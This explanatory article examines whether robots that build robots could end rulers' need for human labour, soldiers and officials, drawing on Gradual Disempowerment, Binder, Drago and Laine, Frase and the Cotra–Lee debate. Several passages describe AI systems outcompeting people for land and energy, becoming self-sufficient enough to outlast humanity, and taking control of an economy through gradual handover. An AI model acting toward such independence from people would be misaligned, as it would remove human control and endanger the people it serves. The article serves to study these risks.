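# Could robots that build robots free rulers from needing a human population?

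## What rulers have needed people for

Every ruler so far has governed through other people. A ruler here means whoever directs a power structure, whether a person, a governing group, a state, or a company with state-like power. A medieval king needed peasants to grow food, men to fight and stewards to collect what his subjects owed him. A modern government needs much the same work from a larger, better-educated population. Since at least 2014, some writers on technology have argued that this dependence could end. If robots did all physical work, including building and repairing robots, and artificial intelligence (AI) did the desk work, a ruler could have goods, an army and a civil service without a population to supply them.

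The argument concerns *instrumental need*, which is a ruler's need for people to provide output, force or administration, as distinct from caring about them. Instrumental need has never guaranteed good treatment (slaveholders needed slaves), but it gives a ruler a reason to keep enough people alive and able to work. If the argument holds, a robot workforce would remove that reason.

### Production, force and administration

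*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists what states have relied on their citizens for: labour to run the economy and the administration, taxes to fund what the state does, and military service. Taxes also depend on labour, because much of what a government taxes is either wages or the things people buy with them. In the United States, around 60 per cent of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, goes to pay for labour, and the paper notes that the share has stayed near that level for over a century. A government that relies on taxing that income needs people who are healthy and skilled enough to earn it. Companies also have reason to treat the people they need well. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays on AI and political power, gives the example of a firm that needs highly skilled staff and must offer them high pay and good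 benefits to stop them going elsewhere.

States that live mainly on income from oil or another resource, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on their people. They tax them little and, as Kulveit and colleagues observe, can act more independently of them. But they still need soldiers and officials, and they spend some of their resource income to keep the army and the social elite loyal.

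Rulers have needed people to fight and to make weapons. The number of fighters they needed has varied with the weapons used. Bronze was scarce, so Bronze Age armies depended on a small elite in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a significant part of the population, and massed infantry replaced the charioteers. According to The Intelligence Curse, which draws on work by MacInnes and colleagues, power spread more widely as a result and economic inequality fell.

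Individual soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and if a government does too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Kulveit and colleagues count both as restraints on the state. Neither depends much on how well soldiers fight, so machines might free a ruler from both even if they were no better in battle than people. In *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014), the economics writer Noah Smith made an early argument of this kind, that popular uprisings could become obsolete once robot armies cost less than infantry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator whose automated army and police follow orders with total loyalty. It also describes how such a force could change hands, through a hidden backdoor, a cyber-attack or the people at the company that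 built it. On that account, the ruler would still have some people to fear, though far fewer.

Every ruler has needed administrators to write the law, apply it to cases, keep records and collect taxes. Much of this work depends on consent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even tax collection depends on most people paying without constant coercion. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Officials also use their own judgement, and sometimes take bribes or build up a following. An AI system that stayed under control would do none of these things, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues expect states to want one.

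The people who do this work take years to raise and train. Before an electrician can start skilled work at about twenty, her family has to raise her, teachers have to teach her to read and calculate, doctors have to treat her injuries, and an older electrician has to show her the trade. A labourer or an infantryman takes somewhat less time, and a surgeon takes much more. All of them need food, housing and care both before and after they start work, and so do the people who provide these things. The families, schools, health care and other services that produce and maintain the people a ruler depends on make up the *social supply chain*. It produces soldiers and tax officials as well as electricians, and Kulveit and colleagues read universal public schooling as partly the state's response to needing them.

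This supply chain is slow, and nobody can speed it up much. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that the critical limit on physical production is that "you cannot manufacture new workers", however cheap machines become. He says this is why countries today consume about four-fifths of what they produce and build so few extra factories, which they would be unable to staff. The delay also means that people must decide early whether to invest in skills. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, which can happen well before machines are able to do the job. If that expectation turns out to be wrong, it would take twenty years to supply the missing electricians.

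### One automated factory, followed upstream

Suppose the owner of an electric motor factory installs robot arms that wind the copper, fit the shaft, close the housing and test the result. The machine operators leave, but someone still has to put the box of parts where the arms can reach it. Ajeya Cotra of the AI-testing organisation METR and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee both mention this sort of leftover job in a published debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* In Lee's version, a simple robot does 90 per cent of the task and a person does the fetching and carrying. A mechanic also has to replace the joints in the arms when they wear out.

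The new joint comes from a different factory. It contains gears, bearings, a sensor and a small circuit board, probably from four suppliers, some of them workshops where people still operate the machines. The gears need steel and the motors need copper, so miners are needed too. Lee points out that mining work is scattered. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 per cent of the job that the robots there cannot do, so these workers cannot all be gathered in one town. Every step also needs electricity. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that AI systems likewise depend on an external grid whose power plants people run.

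Economists do this kind of tracing with *input-output tables*, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s and which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, might show the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal, and the entry for aircraft how much aluminium they take. The American tables that Binder uses cover 402 industries. Workers appear in these tables as a wage bill, but the tracing should go further. The mechanic, the gear-cutter, the miner and the power-plant operator all had parents and teachers, and they all eat and fall ill. The motor factory with no operators therefore still depends on farms, schools and clinics, much as it did before.

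So the owner employs fewer people, but the motors still depend on a great many, now further up the supply chain. Some of that dependence may have moved abroad, which matters to a ruler because a government that imports its copper can neglect its own mining towns without running short.

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks what would happen to a sector's output if no human could work in it any more. For every major sector, today and at any time in the past, she answers that output would fall by 100 per cent. Ploughs, seed drills and combine harvesters would stand idle, and everyone would starve, just as people would have in the year 1000. If the machines were taken away instead, she guesses that yields would drop by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other. A farm that has gone from fifty workers to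 one produces far more per worker, but it would still grow nothing without the remaining worker.

Robots that make robots are supposed to be different because they would also do the upstream jobs. One robot would replace a worn joint, others would cut the gears, dig the copper and run the power station, and still others would build replacements for all of these robots. The motor factory's supply chain would eventually lead back to the motor factory, because the robots working for its suppliers need motors, and no step would require human workers. Such a system is a *self-manufacturing robot workforce*, a network of robots, factories, mines and power plants that can together make and repair all their own kinds of machine without human labour.

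Under this definition, no single machine has to copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publishers describe as a rough research note, argues that individual robots probably could not do so. It considers a network of machines across a set of factories more plausible, with each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that they could reproduce only as a group. Many of the early robots might look like people, because most equipment today is built for human workers, but the workforce would also include machines such as excavators and arms bolted to the floor. Whether such a network could supply everything it needs, a property engineers call closure, is a separate and difficult question.

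In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a related milestone, an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Her test, described in the debate with Lee, is whether the AI systems could keep going if a plague killed everybody. They would have to repair whatever broke, keep their power plants running, and eventually mine quartz and turn it into new chips. Part of her interest is in whether AI systems could drive humans extinct and still survive. In the case of a ruler, at least one person is still alive and giving orders, but the physical requirements are nearly the same, so evidence about one case is usually evidence about the other.

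If a network of this kind could exist, it would affect all three of the ruler's needs at once, because the same factories could make excavators, armed drones and the computers to run an automated civil service.

### Three claims that run together

It is easy to slide from "robots will do the work" to "people will starve". At least three claims lie along the way:

1. Human labour becomes unnecessary.
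2. Rulers lose their instrumental reason to sustain people.
3. People in fact go without support.

A ruler who doesn't need people's labour can still have a selfish reason to sustain them. Suppose the ruler of an island has robots that farm, build, fight, keep records and repair one another, so she needs no human workers. The islanders know where the power cables run and would cut them if they went hungry. Feeding the islanders takes fewer resources than guarding every metre of cable, so she feeds them.

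Now suppose that robot guards become so cheap that she can post them along every cable. She no longer has a selfish reason to feed the islanders. They may still eat, because she grew up among them, or because an old law gives everyone a share of the harvest and the harvest costs her next to nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues treat the threat of an uprising or a coup as a check even on autocrats, and people could still pose that threat after their work had lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues also think that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it could exert much pressure. Whether a ruler would still have a reason to care about people therefore depends on whether they could use force against the ruler, as well as on whether their labour was still useful.

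Human labour can also be unnecessary to different degrees, and Cotra names three of them in Planned Obsolescence. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can just barely produce something by themselves, so that removing the humans would still be a catastrophe, but not a total one. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow it down more than losing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left, because their work is no longer worth the cost of their food and the trouble of dealing with them. A ruler whose economy had only reached adequacy could survive without a population but would be far poorer, which is a strong reason to keep one. That economic reason disappears only when the economy is close to supremacy.

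Several of the writers who worry most about rulers' incentives stop short of predicting neglect. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people lose influence but keep their wealth or even grow richer through investments or state payments, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Binder thinks full automation could turn every state into a petrostate, but says this isn't inevitable, because the machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals. The Intelligence Curse also concedes that an incentive does not make an outcome certain, but it predicts that incentives will win out over the long run, citing the history of farming and industrial societies as evidence.

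Disagreements about the robot workforce concern different items on this list. Some think machines could do all the work, and that rulers would then have no reason to sustain a population. Others doubt that rulers would ever stop needing human workers. They expect that some mechanics, miners or engineers would remain, along with the families, schools and clinics they need. A third group expects rulers to keep supporting people even if nobody's labour is worth anything to them, either because rulers would have other selfish reasons to do so or because they would not need a selfish reason.

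## The case that self-manufacturing robots would end the need

The argument that a ruler could do without a population begins with a claim about software and ends with one about politics. Binder makes part of it, Kulveit and colleagues make another part, and so do Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*. None of them spells out every step. Combining their versions, and staying close to their own terms, gives something like this:

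1. AI will be able to do the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost (technical).
2. AI that can do this work can also operate machinery, so it can do physical work too (technical).
3. An economy run by such AI can produce every input it needs, including its own workers (technical).
4. Machines can also fight, police and administer on a ruler's behalf (mostly technical, though it assumes that the machines obey the ruler).
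5. Governments and companies have looked after people largely because they needed their work, their taxes or their cooperation (political).
6. Machines would therefore end a ruler's instrumental need for a population (conclusion about need).
7. Once the need has gone, some other pressure will push rulers to stop supporting people (political).
8. Rulers will therefore stop supporting people (conclusion about support).

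It is possible to accept that the need would end and reject everything after that, and Binder more or less does.

### From desk work to robots

Binder gives the fullest account of the technical steps. By *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) he means an AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, so that you could give it a task as you would a skilled employee. He thinks current systems are not close to this, and reports that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. But he argues that if AGI arrives, robots will follow.

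His reason is that remote work is already hard in the same ways as physical work. Jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation together demand real-time control, spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects will move, so an AI that could do all such jobs would have the skills to run a machine. Good machines have long existed. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. People began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators in the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater and perform surgery. Binder takes this as proof that a machine can do skilled physical work when competently controlled. The hands don't have to be very good either. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers on a cable with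 no sense of touch.

He expects the robots to be cheap, because a humanoid robot contains much the same kinds of parts as a car. If one costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about a thousand hours, or six weeks. This calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and the cost of the AI, and assumes the robot works as fast as a person. If these made the payback ten times longer, it would still take little more than a year.

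Binder's most important claim about a self-manufacturing workforce is that the autonomous part of the economy would need no human labour and nothing from the part still unautomated. He cannot establish this from his input-output tables alone, because he has to assume that AI-run machines could do the work of the people each industry employs. If the machines couldn't do some of that work, the tables would not show which jobs still needed people.

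Binder does consider leftover jobs, but as an objection to fast growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he answers, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the last tasks too. This is a reasonable defence of fast growth, but it doesn't show that a ruler could do without her population. After growing 20-fold, the economy in Binder's example would employ its entire old workforce on the one task that machines could not do. The ruler would stop needing those workers only if that task were automated too, or if she settled for a much smaller economy.

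### Taxpayers, soldiers and voters

Binder's political argument, under the heading "Power Without People", starts with war. Military planners funded the early input-output tables because they wanted to know how fast industry could switch to making arms, and he thinks military power still depends on industrial capacity. An automated economy could make anything from artillery shells to drones without defence workers, and would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. A state with a small population and an autonomous industrial base could therefore field far more firepower than a much more populous state without one. It would need raw materials, but he thinks many countries have enough. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times a rival's production.

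Self-manufacturing robots would remove an old penalty for misrule. A king who let his peasants starve had fewer men to put in the field, and a neighbour might notice his weakness. In Binder's scenario, the neighbour would judge his strength by his factories instead. The comparison assumes that only one side has automated. If both had, they would compete on land, minerals and how early they started, and having more people would give neither an advantage.

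Binder argues that governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has "quietly underwritten political accountability". He compares people to horses, which worked fields and carried cavalry until the engine made them surplus. Leontief expected the same to happen to human workers. Citizens who neither paid taxes nor fought would lose the leverage they had when the state depended on them. Binder does not claim that governments would necessarily neglect such people.

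Drago and Laine think that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and bureaucracies with a lot of resources, invest in people for two reasons. People bring a return, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or credible threats.

If machines did every job better and more cheaply than people, investing in people would bring no financial return. Drago and Laine argue that nobody would then have a financial reason to fund schools, because pupils would never earn a taxable wage. They accept that parents would still want a human in the classroom, which is why people often name teaching as safe from automation. The state could tax AI companies instead of wages. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a club of mostly rich states. Drago and Laine suggest watching for national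 accounts that become more like those of Norway or Saudi Arabia.

The other reason to invest in people is their effect on who holds power, and it weakens in a different way. Drago and Laine expect AI to increase what the sociologist Michael Mann called *infrastructural power*, a state's capacity to carry out its decisions throughout society. Like Noah Smith, they also think that cheap armed machines could make uprisings hopeless. This argument applies less well to votes than to threats of revolt, because voters can still remove a government after they stop earning. Drago and Laine seem to agree, since they expect autocracies to succumb to the loss of incentive to invest in people and say democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

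Garfinkel (2021), though, predicted in *Is democracy a fad?* that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries. Two of his reasons have nothing to do with robots. Nearly all states were dictatorships until about two centuries ago, and broad social trends, such as the rise of democracy in ancient Greece, have sometimes lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed. His third reason is that, if certain popular theories of democratisation are right, widespread automation would undo the economic changes that allowed democracy to flourish. Elites would have less reason to accept democracy once labour lost its value, and the public would demand more radical redistribution. The argument from automation therefore depends on those theories. Even if they are right, it predicts only the loss of democracy, and a dictatorship could still feed its people.

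Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest of these claims. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because people influence them through explicit choices, such as how to vote or what to buy. People also have an implicit influence, because institutions run on human labour and thought and so have to produce outcomes that people can live with. They think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

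Unlike the other writers, they also argue that if AI systems drafted the statutes, interpreted them and perhaps decided cases, the law could become too complex for citizens to use without an AI's help. Officials might treat human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk, and design procedures that avoid it. People would formally keep their rights but find them increasingly hard to exercise.

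Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. But they claim that even these systems relied on people and would eventually collapse if they failed to support basic human needs. They make this claim in their introduction and cite no cases for it there, and a great many people could die before such a collapse. A regime also needs only the people whose work it uses. So even if the claim is true of the population as a whole, a regime could survive while failing to meet a minority's basic needs.

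Kulveit and colleagues think the state could make matters worse if it tried to solve the problem by taxing the machines and sending everyone the money. If these payments replaced wages, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue, so they would lose their leverage over it and it would gain leverage over them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) share this worry. In *Position*, they propose a tax on the use of AI models and want governments to pass it before those governments have lost all incentive to do so.

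### Rulers who neglect people and institutions that drift

Drago and Laine mostly describe neglect as a choice: states and companies notice that spending on people no longer brings a return, and they cut it. Binder likewise writes of rulers who can safely ignore their people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could be neglected without anyone choosing it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output grows. This could happen through a series of individually sensible decisions. A ministry might start using AI to draft regulations because it is quicker, and a company might replace its buyers with software because a rival has done so. The software might find cheaper suppliers, most of them also automated. A data centre might then outbid a farmer for land and electricity,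 raising the price of food. Organisations that refused to take part would lose ground to those that did.

The ruler is not safe in this version either. Politicians might still make the formal decisions but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law currently is. Owning a lot at the start may not help. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who draws a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A ruler who had built a robot workforce so that she no longer needed her people could likewise lose power.

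The two accounts call for different protections. A ruler who cared about her subjects could choose not to neglect them, but she would find drift much harder to stop, because she would have to keep overruling choices that looked efficient while other states went ahead with them. Drift can also begin long before robots can make all their own parts, as soon as AI systems outcompete people in enough jobs.

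For drift to end in everyone's death, however, the machines would have to manage without people. If power stations still needed human engineers, an economy that priced those engineers out of food would soon have no electricity. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate in 2024 was a 50 per cent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity would gradually hand control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He described this happening through the automation of industries that could together sustain an economy without humans, which a self-manufacturing robot workforce would also have to do.

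The two accounts differ partly in emphasis. Drago and Laine's worst case is also gradual, with AI power winning out over human prosperity because pursuing it brings both money and power.

### Why would rulers stop supporting people?

Losing one reason to sustain people does not give a ruler a reason to stop. Binder's example of horses is a useful test. Farmers gave up horses partly because engines pulled better, but also because a horse eats whether or not it works, and its feed takes up land that could grow something else. Getting rid of the horse therefore saved its owner money. Anyone who argues that people would go the same way needs to explain what a ruler would save by no longer sustaining them, and why the ruler would care.

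The usual argument is that competition would discourage rulers from sharing what the machines produce. Binder expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. By his figures, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, while one that reinvested everything would double roughly every year and be about sixteen times larger than the first after ten years. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to a basic income, arguing that a state that taxed its AI companies to fund one could fall behind states that did not.

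They support this with a model by MacInnes and colleagues. In the model, every possible kind of society is a point on a chart, with human welfare on one axis and the ability to compete on the other. Societies survive only if they compete well enough, and the stronger their rivals, the higher that threshold. A new technology adds points to the chart. If one of them is a harsh society that competes extremely well, it raises the threshold, and kinder societies that used to survive no longer do. The best society that can still survive may then be worse to live in than the best one before. This can happen even if the technology also makes some wonderful societies possible, because those may compete too poorly to survive.

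The model shows how a technology could force states to treat people worse, but not that robots are such a technology. That depends on how much of a state's output is needed to support people. Giving away half of all output would be ruinous for a state in an arms race. If keeping people fed and housed took only 1 per cent, and growth slowed in proportion, Binder's figures imply that the generous state would be only about 5 per cent smaller after ten years. Competition would also stop mattering to a ruler who had no rivals left. Drago and Laine think a single power taking over the world is less likely than continued rivalry. Their main fear about such a takeover is that nobody could do anything if that power turned out to be corrupt, which is a worry about the ruler's character more than about incentives.

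They grant that abundance could soften competition and leave people comfortable even after losing all influence. But they argue that neither competition nor greed has an "intrinsic stopping point", and that nobody should trust the long-run stability of an arrangement in which they have no power.

Peter Frase, an editor at the magazine *Jacobin*, put more weight on scarcity. His essay *Four Futures* (2012) assumes that automation has ended the economy's need for human labour. It describes four possible futures, which differ in whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical. The two hierarchical futures have an elite on top.

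Frase calls the hierarchical future with abundant resources "rentism". Machines can make anything, but a few people own the designs and charge a fee for each copy, even of a cup of tea. The owners no longer need most people as workers but still need them as customers, so the owners as a class have reason to give people money to spend. Each owner would prefer the others to pay. Frase also thinks the rich would want to keep a system of money and class power for its own sake, since nobody can spend a billion dollars on himself, yet hedge fund managers who make that much keep trying to make more.

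Drago and Laine doubt that the powerful would need customers. A state might want territory and a billionaire might want a colony on Mars, and their suppliers could trade with one another without selling anything to the public. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so such an economy would be very different from the present one, but so would any economy that no longer relied on people's work.

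Frase calls his other hierarchical future, in which resources are scarce, "exterminism", and gives it a chapter in *Four futures* (2016), the book that grew out of the essay. A review on the arts site e-flux quotes his argument that once a ruling class no longer depends on exploiting workers, the poor are "merely a danger and an inconvenience", and that its response might range "from repression to outright extermination". Szetela's review describes a world where the rich live in enclaves of automated plenty amid ecological ruin for everyone else, and find killing the poor easier than repressing them for ever.

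In Frase's scheme, automation leads to exterminism only when resources are scarce. The same robots and the same elite, given plentiful resources, produce rentism, in which people still get an income of some kind. According to Szetela, Frase expected some mixture of all four futures, with political struggle deciding the proportions, rather than exterminism alone. Kulveit and colleagues, however, give a reason why scarcity might persist despite abundance. Goods could be plentiful overall while land and energy stayed limited, and a growing machine economy would need both.

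Frase's word "danger" suggests a fear of revolt. A ruler who fears a hungry crowd can feed it, guard against it or kill it, and will presumably weigh the drawbacks of each. Drago and Laine acknowledge that some autocrats have built welfare states because they feared an uprising. But they don't expect welfare to protect people for long, since a ruler can always go back to repression, and AI would make repression easier.

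But if surveillance and drones made revolt hopeless, the poor would also stop being a danger, and the ruler would lose one reason to feed them and one reason to kill them. They would still use food and land. If resources were scarce or a rival was close behind, that could be enough to make the ruler cut them off. A ruler with plenty of robots and land and no serious rival would gain little by cutting people off and lose little by keeping them, so their fate would depend on what she wanted.

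Drago and Laine make a similar point with Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. People whose work had no value would have to rely on benevolence again. The outcomes they describe therefore range from a society like a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on what the machines produce, to human extinction.

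## The case that industry would go on needing people

Timothy B. Lee doubts that people's work will lose its value soon. In a 2026 debate with Lee, Cotra said that self-sufficient AI, the kind that could outlast humanity, would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee put the chance that it would arrive within twenty years at under 10 per cent. His median forecast was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never arrive.

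Lee has reported on robots for years, and they have tended to spread more slowly than he expected. About six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Although the company has grown a lot since then, its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to make them reliable, and too much human maintenance for a business with thin margins.

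Lee thinks that even after somebody builds a prototype humanoid robot with all the physical abilities of a person, making 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable copies would take another 10 to 20 years. He also gives four reasons people would be hard to replace: robots have poor hands, they break down, the jobs they can't do are scattered around the world, and much of what workers know isn't written down.

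### Hands

Lee points out that robots are good at some things people find hard, such as dancing, and bad at picking something up without crushing it. Gripping an object takes exactly the right force, and the human hand has many touch sensors that help people judge it.

He takes some of this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks reports that the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped or missed several matches and took four times as long, even though she could still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles.

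Brooks thinks robots will struggle to learn this skill because nobody knows how to record it. AI systems learned to handle speech, images and text from huge collections of recordings, which existed because people had already found ways to store sounds, pictures and words. There is no comparable way to store touch. Tesla and Figure, two companies that make humanoid robots, have said they will train them on videos of people at work, but a video doesn't show how hard somebody is squeezing. (Brooks has a stake in this argument, since his current company sells warehouse robots with wheels.)

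Robot hands have improved since he wrote that in 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, a survey of the industry from late 2026, the best ones now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. They are still much less sensitive. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says a person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, but no robot hand can.

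Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. Companies already make thousands of humanoids a year, so an AI that could control them well would have plenty of bodies to use. Binder's examples of remote-controlled machines, such as those used in surgery, support this view.

Remote surgery shows that mechanical hands can do some skilled work, but today's humanoids may not have hands that good. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who says that people operating these robots remotely can't feel the forces at the robots' wrists and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Judging from videos, Holson guesses that the operators can place things to within one to three centimetres. That is precise enough for folding towels, but assembling a gearbox takes far more precision. Better software would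 help less if the robots' sensors were still this crude.

Binder also replies that the job can be changed. A robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill if someone mounts the drill on its arm. Brooks's argument is weaker here, because he is mainly attacking the idea that humanoids could take over human jobs without any change to the work. He expects robots of many shapes to do specialised jobs within fifteen years. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. A ruler who built new factories could design the machines in them for robots, but would have more trouble with old mines, pipes and wiring built for people to repair.

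### Breakdowns and repairs

A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows. But he thinks nobody will find a robot worth using if a motor in its elbow wears out every week and it has to go back to the factory.

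Robot hands wear out especially quickly. For *人形机器人的寿命短板*, a Chinese report on the short lives of robot parts, 彭 (2026) interviewed a manager whose company had bought hands that broke after lifting five-kilogram loads about 50 times. The supplier called this an isolated case and said that its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. Geek+, a maker of warehouse robots, said that hands from the leading suppliers last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. Its robots make 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so such hands would last one to two months. Simple two-fingered grippers last much longer but can't pick up everything in a warehouse, so Geek+ settled on three fingers.

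Robot legs may be doing better. Figure's chief executive announced in October 2026 that one of its robots had walked for nine days without stopping, taking 1.2 million steps. The company wanted to find faults that short demonstrations miss. However, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026), the robot walked on a treadmill and drew power from a cable. It carried nothing and met no obstacles.

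The most useful result from a working factory comes from Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. In March 2026 its humanoid spent three hours loading nuts into a machine on a car production line and succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time. Four months later Xiaomi reported 98 per cent, against about 99 per cent for people. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta* (2026) calculated that if each cycle still takes 76 seconds, as it did in March, the robot would fail nearly eight times in an eight-hour shift of about 379 cycles, and a person nearly four. Lee's argument depends less on the success rate than on figures Xiaomi didn't disclose: how often people had to step in, how long they took to fix a failure and how often the robot needed servicing.

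A robot can be worth using even if its parts wear out quickly. Suppose a robot hand costs $2,000 and lasts for a month of continuous work, or about 720 hours. If the robot replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, as in Binder's example, it does $21,600 worth of work before it needs a new hand. The owner can easily afford the replacement, but still depends on people unless robots can make and fit it.

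Armies could face the same difficulty. In *Our New Model Robot Armies*, an article from the late 2010s, Layton cites a forecast that by 2030 a battlegroup of 1,200 soldiers might shrink to 250 or 300 people with several thousand robots. But he also expects such armies to need many highly skilled technicians to maintain the machines. A ruler with such an army would have fewer soldiers to worry about, but the people she still needed would take longer to train.

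### The last one per cent

Lee expects machines to take over most of a job much sooner than all of it. The mine in Chile is only one of his examples of work that a person would have to finish. Somebody will still have to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or wriggle through a crawl space to connect one, and logging also has tasks that machines would leave to people.

He also thinks companies will have little reason to go further, because a simple robot with a person to help it will usually cost less than a humanoid. This is a good argument about companies but a weaker one about rulers, because a ruler who wanted to be independent of her workers might pay a great deal to automate a job that no company would bother with.

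She would first have to find all such jobs, and some are easy to miss. Waymo runs taxis without drivers, but Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts three groups of people who help the cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff give a car instructions when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers go out to do what a car can't, such as shutting a door a passenger left open. The gig workers get around $20 for a job like this, according to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

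Waymo relied on its remote staff more than its passengers could see, as became obvious in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the staff couldn't keep up with the requests, so waiting cars blocked junctions. Once Waymo knew where the problem was, it could reduce its reliance on staff, and it has since started giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed without confirmation more often.

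Cotra expects the remaining jobs to disappear together, and she compares them to office work. Programmers wrote separate software to automate arithmetic and chess, but AI became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, once companies trained it on a very broad range of text. She thinks general-purpose robots will learn physical work in the same way, in which case nobody would have to build a special machine for each job, such as working in crawl spaces.

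Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*, says that when current robots meet tasks they were not well trained for, "the system falls apart rapidly". However, Hindustan Times reports that Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed to control robots, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm, though painting a picture leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Lee points out that Waymo's software could handle 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, and that nobody predicted how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

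Removing the last person from a site could also save more than that person's wages. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs quotes Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey, who estimates that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots pays for the machine. The rest goes on safety systems to protect people from it. A mine with no people wouldn't need most of these. Brooks's advice to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot, a serious problem in a hospital, wouldn't matter in a factory with no people.

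### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but all the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the chip factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. An AI that had read every textbook would still lack this *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that workers have but nobody has written down.

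Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be very profitable. Cotra also argues that an AI with enough general intelligence could relearn the work by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Lee is less sure about the profits. He thinks chip factories have probably already automated most of their routine work, and that the remaining workers are there to handle problems. If so, replacing them would save some wages without producing many more chips. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories, which is hard to do now because so few people have the right training. But if expertise is what limits new factories, as Lee suspects, somebody has to capture what the experts know before robots can use it.

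Some companies are already trying to do this for simpler jobs. Asimov, a firm in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors while they work, and sometimes pays a worker's whole salary if the job is interesting enough. In Shanghai, AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people operate robots remotely to teach them tasks. These methods capture what workers see and how they move, but they would capture much less of what a mechanic feels when a bolt is about to strip, for the reason Brooks gives. They could also miss a fault that appears once every ten years.

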